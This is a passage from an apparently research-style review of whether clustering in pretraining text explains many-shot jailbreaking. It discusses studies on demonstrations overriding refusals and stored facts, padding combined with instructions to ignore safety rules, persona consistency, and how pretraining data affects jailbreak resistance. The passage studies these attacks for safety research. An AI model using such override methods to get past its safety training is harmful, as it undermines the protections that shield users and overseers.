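where sₜ measures how well token t matches the head's query and vₜ is the information the head copies from that token. Dividing both sums by the length of the prompt turns them into averages. As N grows, the copies make up nearly the whole prompt, so each average settles at a fixed value and so does the ratio. Hu and colleagues extended this argument through every layer of a transformer with an unlimited context window and rotary positional encoding, a common way of marking token positions.

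The model's score for the claimed answer minus its score for its original answer therefore also approaches a limit. If the limit is positive, enough repetition makes the model prefer the claim. If it is negative, the model ends up with its original answer however many copies the prompt contains.

Hu and colleagues tested this on six models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, using up to 1,000 copies. At 1,000 copies, their estimate of the limit predicted whether a model's preference would change, with an average accuracy of 80% to 86%. The accuracy depended on whether the change was toward a correct answer, away from one, or between two wrong ones.

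This conflicts with a literal reading of the Dirichlet formula for bursty text, under which any answer becomes the most probable if it occurs often enough. But a many-shot prompt contains different questions answered in the same way, and each adds evidence that a copied sentence would not. Anil and colleagues still saw harmful answers increase beyond 128 demonstrations. The averaging argument may also apply to varied demonstrations, but Hu and colleagues did not prove this. Even if it does, the limit could favor the demonstrated behavior.

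#### Longer prompts and larger models

Adding irrelevant text to a prompt can make a model more likely to give its stored answer instead of one supplied in the prompt. Fu and colleagues tested two models, choosing 300 questions for each that the model consistently answered the same way. They supplied a passage with a different answer and padded the prompt with irrelevant material. As the prompt grew, the models returned to their stored answers more often, especially Llama 3.1 8B.

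In experiments by Sangyeop Kim and colleagues, by contrast, unrelated text made some models refuse less, but only when combined with an instruction to ignore safety rules. The effect on factual answers also varies by model. In *Memory vs. Context?*, placing 128 tokens of unrelated biology text between a false claim and the question raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93% in one Pythia model, but lowered it by 38.8 percentage points in a base version of Ministral 3.

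Model size also seems to have opposite effects in the two cases. In *Memory vs. Context?*, larger models tended to answer from stored facts more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and the share of such answers. But larger models in the Claude 2.0 family needed fewer demonstrations to abandon a trained disposition.

One mechanism could still produce both results. Suppose that each demonstration adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of following the prompt. The numbers here are invented:

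| Model | Starting log-odds | Added by each demonstration | Probability after 1 | Probability after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | −4 | 0.05 | 1.9% | 73% |
| Larger | −8 | 0.20 | 0.04% | over 99.9% |

The larger model initially relies more on its weights than a smaller one does, but it also learns more from each demonstration. Its trained behavior is therefore harder to override with one example but easier to override with a hundred. A single false sentence mostly tests the model's initial reliance on its weights, while a many-shot prompt mostly tests how much it learns from each demonstration. To check this explanation, researchers would need to compare how easily facts and dispositions are overridden in the same models, using the same number of varied demonstrations.

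Refusals may also depend on parts of the network that factual answers don't use. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) reports that disabling attention heads that promote continuation made one kind of jailbreak less effective in Llama 2 7B, while disabling heads that support safety made it more effective. This fits the idea that a pretrained tendency to continue text competes with a trained refusal. However, the attack wasn't many-shot, and the result doesn't show where the tendency to continue came from.

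### Burstiness of conduct

A many-shot prompt repeats a way of answering, so the clustering of conduct may matter more than the clustering of words. Conduct is bursty if a voice, format or stance that has appeared in a document is much more likely than usual to appear there again. Conduct and words can cluster independently. A forum user who insults one person may insult the next in completely different words, while a news story can repeat a surname twenty times and quote people who disagree with each other.

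Suppose one in 1,000 people who answer questions online is habitually rude and insults the asker 90% of the time, while everyone else does so 1% of the time. If one writer gives all the answers in a document, the chance that the writer is habitually rude is about 8% after one insult and 89% after two. The next answer would then be an insult about 80% of the time. If a different, randomly chosen writer gave each answer, the chance that the next one is an insult would stay near 1% however many insults came before. A model trained on single-writer documents would therefore predict better if it continued a pattern of conduct after only a few examples, whether or not any words recurred.

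*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) defines a persona in a related way, as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. But a language model seldom sees a writer's documents together, so persistence within one training window probably matters more for learning from a prompt.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, came closest to varying the consistency of conduct experimentally. They trained small transformers on equations attributed to invented agents. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction. In one version of the data, some agents used the true meaning 80% to 100% of the time for every operator, and others at most 20% of the time. In another version, different agents were truthful about different operators, so an agent's honesty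 about one operator was a poor predictor of its honesty about the rest.

The researchers then introduced new agents and showed the network how each one used some of the operators, leaving out the rest. When the training data included consistent agents, the network gave the true answer a higher probability on the remaining operators if the new agent had been truthful on the operators shown. Without consistent agents, its predictions varied widely. Consistency in the training data thus helped the network generalize an agent's behavior to new cases. But every training example held a single equation and named its agent, so the network stored each agent's habits in its weights instead of inferring them from a series of demonstrations.

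Joshi and colleagues also fine-tuned Alpaca, an instruction-tuned language model. Training on true answers raised its truthfulness on factually unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, and training on false answers lowered it to 10%. Twenty truthful demonstrations in the prompt also improved truthfulness substantially, while ten did not. Truthful or untruthful behavior can therefore carry over from one question to another, although these experiments did not vary the pretraining text.

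No known study measures how strongly conduct clusters within pretraining documents. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) comes close. It scored a million web documents for 23 internal features that can push models toward harmful behavior, then ranked the documents by each feature's average strength. An average doesn't show whether a stance in the first half of a document continues in the second. Church's split-document method would show this if a classifier labeled the conduct in each half.

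### Post-training and scale

Minder and colleagues provide the best evidence that the effects of a change to pretraining text can survive post-training. They trained models with 3 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. For some of the models, they supplemented about 10% of the documents with a short first-person reflection in which an assistant comments on the text in light of a written set of values. After all the models received the same post-training, those trained with the reflections followed the values more closely and resisted jailbreaks better than the others.

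One of these effects grew with scale. The researchers compared spreading reflections throughout pretraining with adding the same reflections only near the end. On a test of risky choices in moral dilemmas, spreading them had an advantage of about 4 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, and 19 points for the larger model.

However, the reflections changed the text's content, not how its words clustered. Adding them near the end improved resistance to jailbreaks at least as much as including them from the start. The benefits also shrank when the style of post-training did not match the reflections. None of the eight jailbreak benchmarks tested many-shot prompts.

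Post-training can also directly raise or lower a model's deference to its context. In *Memory vs. Context?*, post-training lowered the share of answers drawn from memory by an average of 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 models and by 5.0 in the reasoning versions of Ministral 3, but raised it by 20.9 in the instruction-tuned versions of Ministral 3. Changes this large could hide a modest effect of burstiness.

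Post-training may leave the underlying mechanism in place. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) concluded that safety fine-tuning changes a model only minimally, and Arora and colleagues found that instruction tuning mainly lowered the starting probability of unwanted behavior. But Ackerman and Panickssery later flattened the many-shot curve for insults with targeted fine-tuning, so post-training can counteract whatever pretraining contributes. The effect of scale is also uncertain, because breaking the parallel structures in GPT-2's training text did proportionally less damage to its larger versions.

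### The nearest thing to a direct test

A direct test would vary burstiness in pretraining, use post-training to give every model the same disposition, and measure how many demonstrations it takes to override it. No study found so far does all of this. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, because it compares models with different pretraining text and the same safety training.

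The study used 25 pretraining datasets that differ in their sources, filtering and deduplication. For each dataset, it took three published models with 1 billion parameters, trained from different random seeds. Two copies of each model received the same safety post-training with the examples in different orders, which produced 150 models. Each of these responded 20 times to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

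Dataset choice accounted for 49% of the variation in how often the models failed to refuse, with an uncertainty range of 12% to 70%. Differences between pretraining runs on the same dataset accounted for 32%, and post-training order for 19%. Pretraining text can therefore affect resistance to jailbreaks even after identical post-training, which the argument depends on.

The choice of dataset had much less influence on which prompts succeeded. Chang and colleagues compared pairs of models by correlating their non-refusal rates across prompts. The average correlation was 0.984 for two post-trained copies of the same base model, 0.811 for models from different runs on the same dataset, and 0.779 for models trained on different datasets.

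None of this shows that burstiness was responsible. The datasets probably differ in topic, quality and harmful content as well as in repetition. Chang and colleagues did not measure the datasets' burstiness or test how override grows with the number of demonstrations.

In 23.4% of their comparisons of two datasets using one model from each, the ranking by vulnerability was the reverse of the ranking based on all six models per dataset. An experiment that trains only one model on bursty text and one on less bursty text could therefore mistake an unusual run for an effect of burstiness.

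### Scale, length and missing safety training

Larger models often learn more from their prompts, but scale alone doesn't seem to explain override. Unsafe answers increased with Italian demonstrations even in models with only 2 to 8 billion weights. Ackerman and Panickssery describe many-shot jailbreaking as a general phenomenon of models with sufficient size and context, independent of any particular training regimen. But these models all learned from human text, which is bursty, so the generality of the effect isn't evidence against burstiness. Scale more plausibly affects how well a model applies what it learned from that text.

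Context length explains some results that learning from demonstrations cannot, such as the harmful answers that Llama 3.1 70B gave after meaningless text in Sangyeop Kim's experiments. It doesn't explain why demonstrations of insults produce insults, or why Fu's models returned to their stored answers as irrelevant text accumulated.

In pretraining, window length is also hard to separate from repetition, because longer windows of ordinary text contain more repetition. Uzunoglu and colleagues varied the training window but did not test whether this affected trained dispositions.

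A lack of safety training on long prompts has better experimental support as a cause of override than bursty text does. Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned on long many-shot prompts and largely removed the effect of further demonstrations for insults. Anil and colleagues had not managed this with short ones, although the two studies also differed in other ways.

Missing safety training can explain why a model stops refusing, but not why it shifts toward the demonstrated behavior. Base models learn from demonstrations without any safety training. Command R also answered in the wrong language much more often after a single demonstration, even though the prompt was short and the behavior was unrelated to safety.

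Bursty pretraining text could therefore produce a tendency to continue patterns, which inadequate safety training then fails to limit. If burstiness contributes, models pretrained on burstier text should need fewer demonstrations to override the same disposition than models pretrained on less bursty text, given identical post-training. If inadequate safety training is the whole explanation, both groups should need the same number.
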